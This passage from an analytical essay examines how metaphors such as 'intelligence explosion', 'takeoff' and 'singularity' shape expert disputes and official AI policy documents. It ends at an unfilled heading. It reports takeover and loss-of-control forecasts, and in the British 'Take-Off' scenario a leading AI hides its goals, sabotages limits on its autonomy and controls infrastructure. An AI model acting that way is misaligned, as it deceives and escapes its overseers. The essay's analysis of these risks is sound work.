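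Corner and Pidgeon report that they changed fewer than a dozen words, but the two quotations differ by more than that, in both information and imagery. The volcano version tells readers that eruptions cool the earth for a while, which is evidence that the method might work. The other version mentions chemicals, heavy machinery and hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas. The unpleasant sound of the plain language may therefore explain the difference in readers' responses as much as the appeal of the metaphor does. Corner and Pidgeon acknowledged a similar problem with the word "inject", which implies that the planet is a patient.

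Mahajan and colleagues later ran an American experiment that described solar geoengineering as either natural or unnatural, and found no effect on support for research. Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), who cite both this and the British result in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, also examined 71 American news articles from 2014 to 2022. Slightly more than half discussed whether the technology was natural, while 87 percent discussed whether it was risky, mostly to emphasise the dangers. In their own experiment, fuller messages built from the arguments in the news had a "powerful and durable" effect on opinion, where "durable" meant about five days. This fits the meta-analysis of political metaphors, in which whole messages had more effect than single words.

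Outside the laboratory, people hear more than one metaphor for the same technology. A University of Nottingham blog post on recent British coverage of solar geoengineering contrasts "planetary sunscreen", which suggests protection, with "dimming the sun", which one newspaper associated with a Bond villain. The second phrase is also fairly literal.

Policy has not matched the friendly image created by the volcano comparison. British scientists cancelled a planned outdoor test of equipment for spraying particles in 2012 amid a dispute over patents. Tennessee banned the release of chemicals to affect the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida passed a similar ban in 2025. The comparison could still have softened opinion a little in each place, but other concerns outweighed it.

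### Metaphors that outlasted their facts

The phrase "grey goo" outlasted the theory behind it. According to Drexler, researchers had begun to discard the idea of small self-replicating machines more than ten years before he publicly gave up the phrase. Newspapers could keep using it because no event could contradict it. The absence of grey goo could mean that the danger was imaginary or only that it had not arrived yet. "Runaway" was similarly hard to disprove in the nuclear debate, since years of safe operation never prove that the next year will be safe.

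"Progress" was easier to discredit because it implied that experts had the technology under control, and an accident at one reactor in Pennsylvania could undermine that claim within days. An alarming metaphor therefore tends to be harder to refute than a reassuring one. If this holds for AI, a serious accident would discredit "gentle singularity" more than a decade without one would discredit "intelligence explosion".

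Scientists who regret a metaphor have little power to withdraw it. Drexler had invented "grey goo" and was a leading authority on the machines it described. Yet an Australian newspaper reporting his retreat quoted him as saying that there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that it could produce a far more serious danger. Kopp and colleagues, who criticized "tipping point", had not even coined the phrase. Executives revived "singularity" after most AI safety researchers had dropped it.

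Grey goo is the closest of these older metaphors to the intelligence explosion. People inside each field coined the terms to describe machines that did not yet exist. Both terms describe a process in which each product helps make the next, and both leave the source of the raw materials mostly unexplained. Drexler's experience suggests that, for people who warn about AI, causing a panic is a smaller danger than having other scientists reject a sober argument because of its lurid name.

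The comparison with grey goo is limited because nobody had built a replicator, so the argument was about theory and the public could ignore it. More than a billion people use AI, and companies keep releasing stronger systems. In that respect AI is more like nuclear power in 1979, with a working industry, a large audience and frightening stories already in circulation. *Time* published its "Nuclear Nightmare" cover within two weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, while the commission President Carter appointed under the mathematician John Kemeny took about six months to establish what had gone wrong.

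## Do the metaphors cause disagreement among AI experts?

AI experts disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming, how fast a takeoff would be, and whether the singularity has already begun. Some of these arguments would probably end if the two sides explained what they meant. *Verbal Disputes*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes a way to identify them.

Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always facing him from the other side. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its side, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel went, so once they separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

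Few disputes are this clear, because people often can't define the words they use. Chalmers therefore suggests banning the disputed word. The two sides then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose truth would settle at least part of the original argument. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and a clearer statement of it. If they can't, they were probably arguing only about the word. The exception is a word so basic that no others can replace it, as "good" may be.

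For questions such as "What is free will?", Chalmers's shortcut is for the two sides to give each definition its own label, say "freedom 1" and "freedom 2", and then compare what they believe about each.

Many disputes are only partly verbal, and two people can seem to agree because they use the same word for different things. Some verbal disputes also matter in practice. Chalmers gives the examples of "torture" and "terrorism", because people judge an act differently once they accept that either word applies to it.

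### Three meanings of "singularity"

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk organisation he co-founded, Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought on what "singularity" means. Each has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past did. | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. |
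| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody can predict what such minds would do, so the future after them is completely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and superintelligence soon follows. |

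Yudkowsky associated accelerating change with Kurzweil, the event horizon with Vinge, and the intelligence explosion with Good and himself. He argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who predicts the technology of 2099 by extrapolating from past improvements in computer chips has to assume that people can foresee what superhuman minds will do, which the event-horizon school denies. They also have to assume that progress will stay on the same curve after such minds arrive, which the explosion school denies.

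Without the word "singularity," these schools would still disagree, for example about whether people today can predict the technology of 2099. The shared word made them look like allies, so here the metaphor caused false agreement more than disagreement. The same may be true of Altman and Musk, who both said in 2026 that humanity was in the singularity. In the remarks reporters quoted, neither explained which of the three claims he meant.

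Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste", and they still do. Smith's introduction to Naam's essay of September 2026, for example, describes a widespread belief that self-improving AI will lead to a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM", which will create a technological singularity. A sceptic could be denying the speed, the feedback or the unpredictability.

### How slow is a slow takeoff?

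Experts have measured takeoff in at least two ways. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* measured it by elapsed time. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a slow takeoff in his sense lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed measuring it by world economic output instead. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

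World output has recently taken more than twenty years to double. Doubling it in four would require growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be an enormous economic boom. AI Impacts searched estimates of past output for times when growth sped up more abruptly than his definition of slow allows. The clearest case was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled within a thousand years, though it had never before doubled within four thousand. Another probably occurred around the beginning of farming, but the estimates for such early periods are very rough.

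*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a simple model. Suppose that AI can replace people in any job and that its output triples every year. If human output starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, and AI starts at 1.4, the figures look like this:

| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
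| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles in the fifth, so this takeoff is slow by the first test in Christiano's definition. Bostrom would call it moderate, and most people living through it would surely call it fast. Christiano's definition also has a second test, that output should double over eight years before it first doubles over two. The takeoff is fast by that test, because output first doubles over two years starting soon after year 2, and most of the eight years before that had ordinary growth.

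Two experts who argue about whether AI takeoff will be slow may expect the same thing, but part of the dispute would remain even if nobody used the word "takeoff". Christiano thought that weaker AI systems would transform the world before anyone built a very powerful one, because a worse version of an invention is usually easier to build and almost as useful. He accepted that nuclear weapons were an exception. Yudkowsky thought that weaker systems might matter much less, so a very powerful one could arrive while the world still looked fairly normal. The disagreement is also a matter of degree, since Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

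Some forecasters object to measuring takeoff by world output, because people could lose control of AI before it had much effect on the economy. Christiano now takes that danger very seriously. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. In September 2026 he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

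In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapidly accelerating AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thought fully automating AI research could easily take from several months to several years. In the six months after that, algorithms might advance more than they had in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, though he stressed that these numbers were his own beliefs and not the results of a precise model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano said in November that AI might take over within six to twelve months.

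Even these warnings are compatible with a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 but construction, laboratory work and regulation delayed its economic effects, world output could double over four years before it doubled in a single year. That would count as a slow takeoff even if people had lost control of AI at the start. An expert's forecast of a slow takeoff therefore doesn't mean that officials have plenty of time.

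### What 25 researchers disagreed about

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, often because they thought it would speed up all the others.

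This doesn't mean that 80 percent of AI researchers think so. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. They deliberately included people with contrary views and make no claim about a consensus.

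The participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "singularity" in much the same sense, and only two disliked the term "intelligence explosion". This suggests the words didn't cause most of their disagreements. But the interviewers defined terms when they first came up, which probably made usage more uniform than in an ordinary argument.

The definition of "intelligence explosion" also combined the claims that AI would develop better AI, faster each time, that capabilities would grow exponentially, and that the process would eventually continue without human intervention. Someone could accept the first and reject the last. One participant, who liked the word "singularity", combined two of Yudkowsky's schools. He said, "I view it as an event horizon", because he couldn't see what would follow such rapid self-improvement.

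Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while university researchers more often expected serious obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be "much more gradual" than talk of an explosion suggests. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

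Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. These disagreements are about what AI can do, and the participants could state them without the metaphors. In 22 of the interviews, participants discussed milestones or evidence that might change their minds. One PhD student wanted to see AI invent a new method for the later stages of training and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). A professor in China would be impressed by 10,000 lines of correct code.

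The two groups also had different incentives. University researchers described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said people who raised these scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said their leaders encouraged such discussions, and that they themselves had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that the companies need investors and so have reason to exaggerate.

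The metaphors may contribute to this divide by making the subject sound disreputable, much as "grey goo" did for nanotechnology. The interviews can't show whether academics avoid the subject because of its vocabulary or because they find the idea implausible.

Older surveys avoided this problem by leaving out the word "explosion". In 2016 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In both years, roughly half of respondents gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. This is quite good evidence that the disagreement doesn't depend on the metaphor. The answers are now mainly of historical interest, because AI was doing little AI research in either year.

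### Squealing microphones and phase changes

Sceptics of the intelligence explosion also use metaphors. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares self-improving AI to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The sound loops until it becomes a harsh noise.

The comparison is a weaker objection than it seems, because microphone feedback is also a runaway process. The sound grows whenever the amplifier adds more on each trip round the loop than the room absorbs, which is equivalent to a chain reaction with a multiplication factor above 1. The noise stops growing when the equipment reaches its limit, and by then the loudest frequency has drowned out the others. So the comparison supports Salvaggio's fear that AI systems will converge on the same few ideas, but it doesn't show that the systems will stop improving before they become dangerous.

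Salvaggio's argument is stronger than the image. Recent models have improved most at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, because developers train them on such tasks. Research also takes judgement, and copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. Salvaggio cites the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents wrote poor research papers. But those agents didn't train their own successors, so the experiment didn't test whether a self-improvement loop degenerates into noise.

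*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents working on AI research have a source of new information besides their own output, because they can try a change, measure the result and keep what works. In fields such as biology, they would often have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments. Stated without the microphone metaphor, the remaining question is whether practice on problems with checkable answers also teaches AI to choose good problems, which is still unsettled.

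In a September 2026 note, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he thought a chart published by Anthropic did not imply an intelligence explosion, though some readers saw signs of one. The chart showed how much of the company's research AI could do. Narayanan listed six things that people were confusing, in a chain with "not equal" signs between them: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating whole processes, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion.

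The chain is a useful version of Chalmers's test because it splits one large claim into smaller ones that people can check separately. A company could automate many tasks without making faster progress, for example if checking the results took all the time saved. But the signs show only that the steps differ, so one step can still lead to the next. Judging whether it does requires evidence about each link, such as METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic.

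Narayanan also predicted that when AI could do nearly all the work under human supervision, "it won't be a phase change". A phase change is a sudden transformation, such as ice melting after a small rise in temperature. The phrase restates his conclusion, for which he gave separate reasons. Many software companies already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He also expected people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, because it is hard to specify well enough to hand over to AI.

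The software example is weaker evidence about AI research, because a company that builds a better AI model gets better programmers as a result, unlike one that writes a better hotel-booking program. A better objection is that the work between tasks limits how much AI can speed up research. If that work takes up 10 percent of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast.

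Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of progress into months or less. A tenfold speed-up would qualify, since two years of progress would take about ten weeks. The definition doesn't require a sudden jump or the complete removal of people. Narayanan could therefore be right that there will be no phase change and that people will remain a bottleneck, and an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it could still happen. He disagrees with them only if he also expects the bottleneck to keep the speed-up small.

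Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology". Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the phrase is less dismissive than it sounds. They mainly object to treating AI as something like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Anyone who rejects their view because AI will transform the economy is therefore disagreeing with them only about what "normal" means.

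"Normal technology" also can't be used to argue that recursive self-improvement won't happen. In a July 2026 talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct unless and until a discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement. That limit is reasonable, but it means the case against an intelligence explosion has to come from his evidence about work and bottlenecks.

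### What remains in dispute

The disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has begun is mostly about what the term means. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened. Axios requires AI to help build successors repeatedly with minimal human guidance. By the broader definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which includes cases where people still do nearly all the work, it began years ago. People using any of these definitions can accept the Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues quote. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent.

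Mowshowitz's November article covers a post by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, about what to call recursive self-improvement. Ball had been more concrete in February, when he predicted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI systems making up most of it. People can check this forecast without agreeing on what "recursive" means, though they would have to agree on how to count AI workers.

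Arguments about "timelines" have a similar problem. Mowshowitz lists six events whose dates forecasters might be predicting, including AI taking over AI research, visible AI takeover and everyone's death. He accepts that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but still thinks it is useful to talk about the point when it has clearly begun.

Some opponents also answer different questions. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the engineer George Hotz (writing as geohot, 2026) argues that there will be no hard takeoff because physical work is slow. A chip takes three months to make even though people are barely involved, and a boat from China takes three weeks. Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with an explosion in software running on existing chips. Hotz's argument applies to how quickly superintelligent software could change factories and armies, but much less to how quickly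 companies could create it.

Different wording would not settle the central dispute, which is over whether automated AI research would keep accelerating. Chan and colleagues identify four things that could prevent it: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that AI can't do, and processes that take a fixed time, such as training runs of three months or more. They cite central estimates of r, the return on research effort, of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, all above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

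The need for computing power may be the biggest obstacle, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models. Software alone still could if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but nobody yet knows whether they can.

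Experts' recent changes of mind also suggest that the metaphors are not the main cause of disagreement. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He said he had changed his mind over three months of debates and watching AI progress on tasks with checkable answers. "Explosion" and "takeoff" were in use throughout the year, so they probably don't explain the change.

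The metaphors may have more influence on which disagreements experts spend time on. Smith wrote in November that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across in San Francisco or on technology blogs centred on an intelligence explosion.

Researchers can't settle their disagreement about how strong the feedback is without better data. To estimate r properly, they need to know how AI companies divide their spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for the AI systems that do research. Most of the people arguing about an intelligence explosion don't have the companies' figures.

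## Which of these metaphors appear in official documents on AI?

Officials have to decide whether to plan for an intelligence explosion before experts agree on whether one is coming. Their documents usually go through several rounds of comment, so the metaphors in them have been edited more than those in a blog post.

### Identifying a metaphor

Searching for the words and counting them is the simplest method, but it also picks up unrelated uses. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which British officials developed in 2023, a search for "explosion" finds both "intelligence explosion" and a reference to a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. A search for "taken off" finds a remark about AI in banking and healthcare. A count also doesn't show whether officials use a word themselves, quote someone else's use of it or warn against it, and it misses passages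 that express the same idea in other words.

Linguists have a stricter method. A group called Pragglejaz published the best-known version in 2007. The analyst reads the whole text, works out what each word means there, and asks whether it has a more basic meaning elsewhere, usually a more concrete one. The word is a metaphor if the two meanings differ but readers can understand the first by comparing it with the second. "Take-off" passes easily, because its basic meaning is an aircraft leaving the ground. "Threshold" passes if its basic meaning is the sill of a door. "Exponential" usually fails, because the growth it describes is often literally exponential.

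Stone builds on this method in *Narrative Frames*. Researchers had been giving similar images different labels, such as "war", "battle" and "conflict", which made their results hard to compare. Stone took 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database, grouped them by hand, and compared the groups with 82 published studies of political language. This produced 49 frames: 22 main frames, such as war and journey, and 27 variants, such as the journey as a race.

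None of the 49 frames in Stone's system is a physics frame. "Take-off" could count as a journey or as a machine. Stone had the same difficulty classifying a metaphor that presents a nation's future as the path of a boat, and chose "journey" because the image emphasises movement. "Explosion" might go under war, and "singularity" fits almost none of the frames. Two analysts could easily disagree about such cases, and Stone leaves it to future research to measure how often they do. The system relies entirely on publications in English.

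Stone's system sorts metaphors but doesn't count them in AI policy documents. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach came closer to a survey of such documents in *Talking AI into Being* (2022), which compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They focused on the strategies' narratives more than on individual words, and found them strikingly similar. All four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and called on the nation's leaders to act. Critics of "event horizon" and "takeoff" object to the same sense of inevitability, but the strategies created it largely by invoking national history and international competition.

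The European Parliament's short briefing *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) also did not discuss physics metaphors. It focused on "intelligence", a human quality borrowed for the technology's name, and on the "race" to develop AI. It argued that AI metaphors emphasise competition at the expense of cooperation, and asked whether new ones could suggest other ways to judge success.

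### Five stages and 55 comparisons

A metaphor can affect policy long before anyone drafts a law. Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI distinguishes five stages, starting with invention. After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners denounced cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to see computers only as tools to think with. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987, four years after the American military started a $1 billion programme to build "machines that think".

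At the second stage, a metaphor influences which academics study a technology. Comparing software code to legal text, for example, encouraged lawyers to study how code affects society. At the third stage, a metaphor influences the political agenda. Even a definition matters here, because which country seems "ahead" in AI depends on what counts as AI.

In the fourth stage, policymaking, officials who think of AI as a product will turn to product-safety rules, which miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a model and deal poorly with harms to people's rights. Metaphors for data have similar effects. Calling data oil suggests that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while calling it labour suggests that the people who produced it have a claim to it.

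At the last stage, metaphors enter legislation and the courts. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called these systems collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures, which suggests illegal copying. Others compared them to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests the makers did nothing wrong. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war.

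The five stages are a useful guide to where to look for a metaphor's influence, but the examples don't prove that the metaphors caused the outcomes. Soviet hostility to cybernetics, for instance, was part of a wider campaign against American ideas.

Maas also catalogues 55 comparisons for AI in five groups, with the concerns each one raises for policymakers:

| What the comparison describes | Examples | Concerns it raises |
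|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A black box; an alien | Nobody can explain its decisions; it may deceive people |
| How it works | An evolutionary process; autocomplete on steroids | It may find perverse solutions; it lacks real understanding |
| How people relate to it | An animal; a frontier | Who is liable for what it does; risks that nobody understands well yet |
| How people use it | A judge; the new electricity | Fair procedure; effects on every industry at once |
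| Its side effects | A pollutant; a black swan | Damage to public information; rare catastrophes |

"Singularity", "explosion", "event horizon" and "takeoff" are not among the catalogue's 55 entries. The closest are probably "nuclear weapons", which presents AI as a strategic asset, and the complex adaptive system, which draws attention to "critical thresholds". The absence of the four terms is weak evidence that policymakers avoid them, because the catalogue mainly collects comparisons for AI itself, whereas "explosion" and "takeoff" describe how AI might develop. The terms may also be less useful to lawyers, since courts seldom have to decide whether progress is explosive, though they can decide whether a chatbot is more like a search engine or an author.

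"Frontier" is in the catalogue, and British officials use it constantly. "Frontier AI" is their government's term for the most capable models. The word suggests danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild territory with few laws. Avoiding metaphors would not make a document neutral either. Maas cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by comparison with human performance. According to Maas, they suggest that this could steer policy towards future threats.

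### The words in six documents

Six documents by or for public bodies show how far official writing uses the physics terms. Two are sets of scenarios from the British Government Office for Science, the 2023 set and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The others are the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website *AI Act Documents*; the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024); a chart that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published in June 2025; and the International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review of the evidence written for governments and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

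| Document | Word or phrase | Whose voice | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 scenarios | "intelligence explosion" | Unnamed experts, then the office | An extreme outcome, unlikely by 2030 |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 scenarios | "take-off" | The office, including in a title | Progress much faster than current trends |
| The same | "exponential" | The office | Growth in computing power, among other things |
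| Dallas Fed chart | "singularity" | The bank's economists | Two extreme paths for income per person |
| EU AI Act | "chain reaction" | The legislators | An accident whose effects spread |
| Biden administration, 2024 memorandum | Automating the development of other models | The White House | An ability for officials to test |
| International AI Safety Report | "loss of control" | The report's experts | AI that operates outside anyone's control |

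The Dallas economists, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, used "singularity", the most dramatic word in the six documents, in something close to its mathematical sense. One line on their chart shows income per person rising almost vertically after a benign singularity, and another shows it falling to zero because humanity has died out. They saw little evidence for giving either outcome much weight, and expected AI to raise living standards gradually.

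The AI Act uses the nuclear metaphor "chain reaction" in a list of the risks posed by the most capable models. The phrase refers to an event whose harmful effects spread through a city, a field of activity or a community, not to AI improving itself, so a word search alone could mislead. The same list separately mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which is the basic idea of recursive self-improvement, but it does not connect this process to the metaphor or give it a dramatic name.

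### From "explosion" to "take-off" in Britain

The two British reports offer the best comparison because the same office wrote both, using much the same method. Each describes five possible futures for 2030 that government departments can use to test their plans.

The Government Office for Science used "intelligence explosion" in two ways in its first report. In a passage on self-improvement, it put the phrase in quotation marks and said "some experts" believed that AI able to edit its own code might lead to one. It used the phrase without quotation marks in a list of "wildcards", which it considered possible but not likely by 2030. In that wildcard, an AI system repeatedly improves itself, leading to an intelligence explosion and then a superintelligence that outperforms every human at every task. The office noted that experts disputed this possibility, but suggested that its effects would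 be large enough for policymakers to consider it.

By June 2026 the Government Office for Science had dropped the phrase and moved something close to the idea into one of its five main scenarios, "Take-Off", which describes automated AI research "triggering rapid recursive improvements". In this scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 and compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years.

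The change is smaller than it looks. Self-improving AI was already at the top of the capability scale in 2023, and the AI in "Take-Off" is less powerful than the superintelligence in the wildcard. The office doesn't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is or explain why it dropped "explosion". An editor may have preferred a shorter title.

"Take-Off" replaced a scenario called "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a title that suggests things could go either way. In "Take-Off", the leading AI system hides its real goals, sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, and controls critical infrastructure. The scenario has the lowest possible score for security, whereas "Knife's Edge" scored four out of five for safety. Someone who saw only the five titles might still pick "Take-Off" as the good scenario, because the term suggests speed and, to an economist, may suggest a country growing rich.

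The office explains "taken off" as "rapidly accelerated" compared with current trends. Unlike Bostrom's definition, this one depends on the current trend. The report gives two growth rates for the length of task that AI can complete. One is a doubling about every seven months. The other is a rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means doubling about every three months. If the first is the current trend, AI should have been able to complete tasks of only about 40 minutes by February 2026, so a take-off may already have begun by the office's definition. The figures come from different publications and may not be strictly comparable, but anyone checking whether the scenario was coming true would need to choose between them.

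The scenario's economic growth is also modest for a takeoff. It reaches roughly 3 percent a year, the level of Britain's post-war boom, though the office thinks it could go much higher in the 2030s. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would mean world growth of about 19 percent a year.

An editor could rename the scenario "Rapid Acceleration" without changing anything else in it. "Race" would be much harder to remove, because in the scenario developers neglect safety and people dismiss warnings about the leading system as a result of the arms race between the United States and China. Stone notes that the race metaphor can draw attention to speed and away from what lies "beyond the finish line", and that "arms race" adds the enemies and high stakes of war. The office uses the word to warn about competition, whereas the European Parliament worried about metaphors that encourage it. In both cases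 the influential metaphor comes from sport and war, not physics.

### Do officials keep the entailments?

Officials who avoid "explosion" may still accept what it implies. In the 2026 scenarios, they do so selectively.

The Government Office for Science describes "a feedback loop of increasingly accelerating progress" in which each generation of AI helps to train the next. This is Good's argument without his "explosion" metaphor, with the added claim that each cycle is faster than the last. The office also gives conditions that the word "explosion" does not convey. AI would probably have to master tasks whose results are hard to check, and to produce original ideas. Otherwise, people's decisions could become the slowest step in a highly automated laboratory.

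The phrase "automated AI R&D" also allows for degrees more easily than "intelligence explosion" does, since few people would speak of a partial explosion. In the slower scenarios, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. In the middle ones, it automates a large share of the research, but returns diminish as computing power and good data run short. Automation leads to rapid recursive improvement only in "Take-Off". In terms of the earlier growth equations, the middle scenarios correspond roughly to a value of r, the return on research effort, that is too low to sustain runaway growth.

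The office rejects the idea of a single moment of ignition and advises policymakers not to "over-fixate on the threshold of 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks). There is no agreed, precise definition of AGI, and AI could transform society well before reaching it. A count of the word "threshold" would include this passage, even though it warns against focusing too much on one.

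The office still predicts "large and sudden shifts in the workforce" from 2029 in "Take-Off", but it uses the same words in a scenario where AI progress merely continues, so the suddenness doesn't depend on a takeoff. The British government doesn't intervene in "Take-Off" or the other four scenarios, because the office left out British policy so that departments could test their own. The office often adds "without intervention" to its worst predictions, which implies that intervention could make a difference.

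"Loss of control" conveys much of the same idea as "event horizon". The International AI Safety Report uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The report treats this point of no return as a possible outcome, whereas Altman's "we are past the event horizon" places it in the past. "Loss of control" also covers cases with no clear threshold, which the metaphor excludes. The Government Office for Science, for example, describes one route in which people gradually hand over more and more decisions to AI. The AI Act uses the even drier phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

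The Biden administration's memorandum told officials to arrange voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. The tests were to examine, among other things, whether a model could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Testers can work with that question directly, whereas they would first have had to translate "look for signs of an intelligence explosion" into a similarly specific one.

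This doesn't prove that the ideas in the documents came from the metaphors. Good gave an argument for feedback as well as a name for it, and officials could have learned the argument from researchers without thinking of a bomb. To show that the metaphor mattered, someone would have to find a claim that officials accepted because of the metaphor, even though the evidence did not support it.

Inevitability is the idea most likely to have passed from these metaphors into official documents. Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning and chose three of the five, including "Take-Off". It treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption, reasoning that the question for health care was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That left out both scenarios in which progress slows. The choice is defensible, since a health department has little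 influence over AI companies and this one wanted to test itself against severe pressures. But a hospital plan that depends on better AI should also be tested against its late arrival. The word "take-off" may not have influenced the choice, because the other two chosen scenarios have quite different titles.

### Chinese documents

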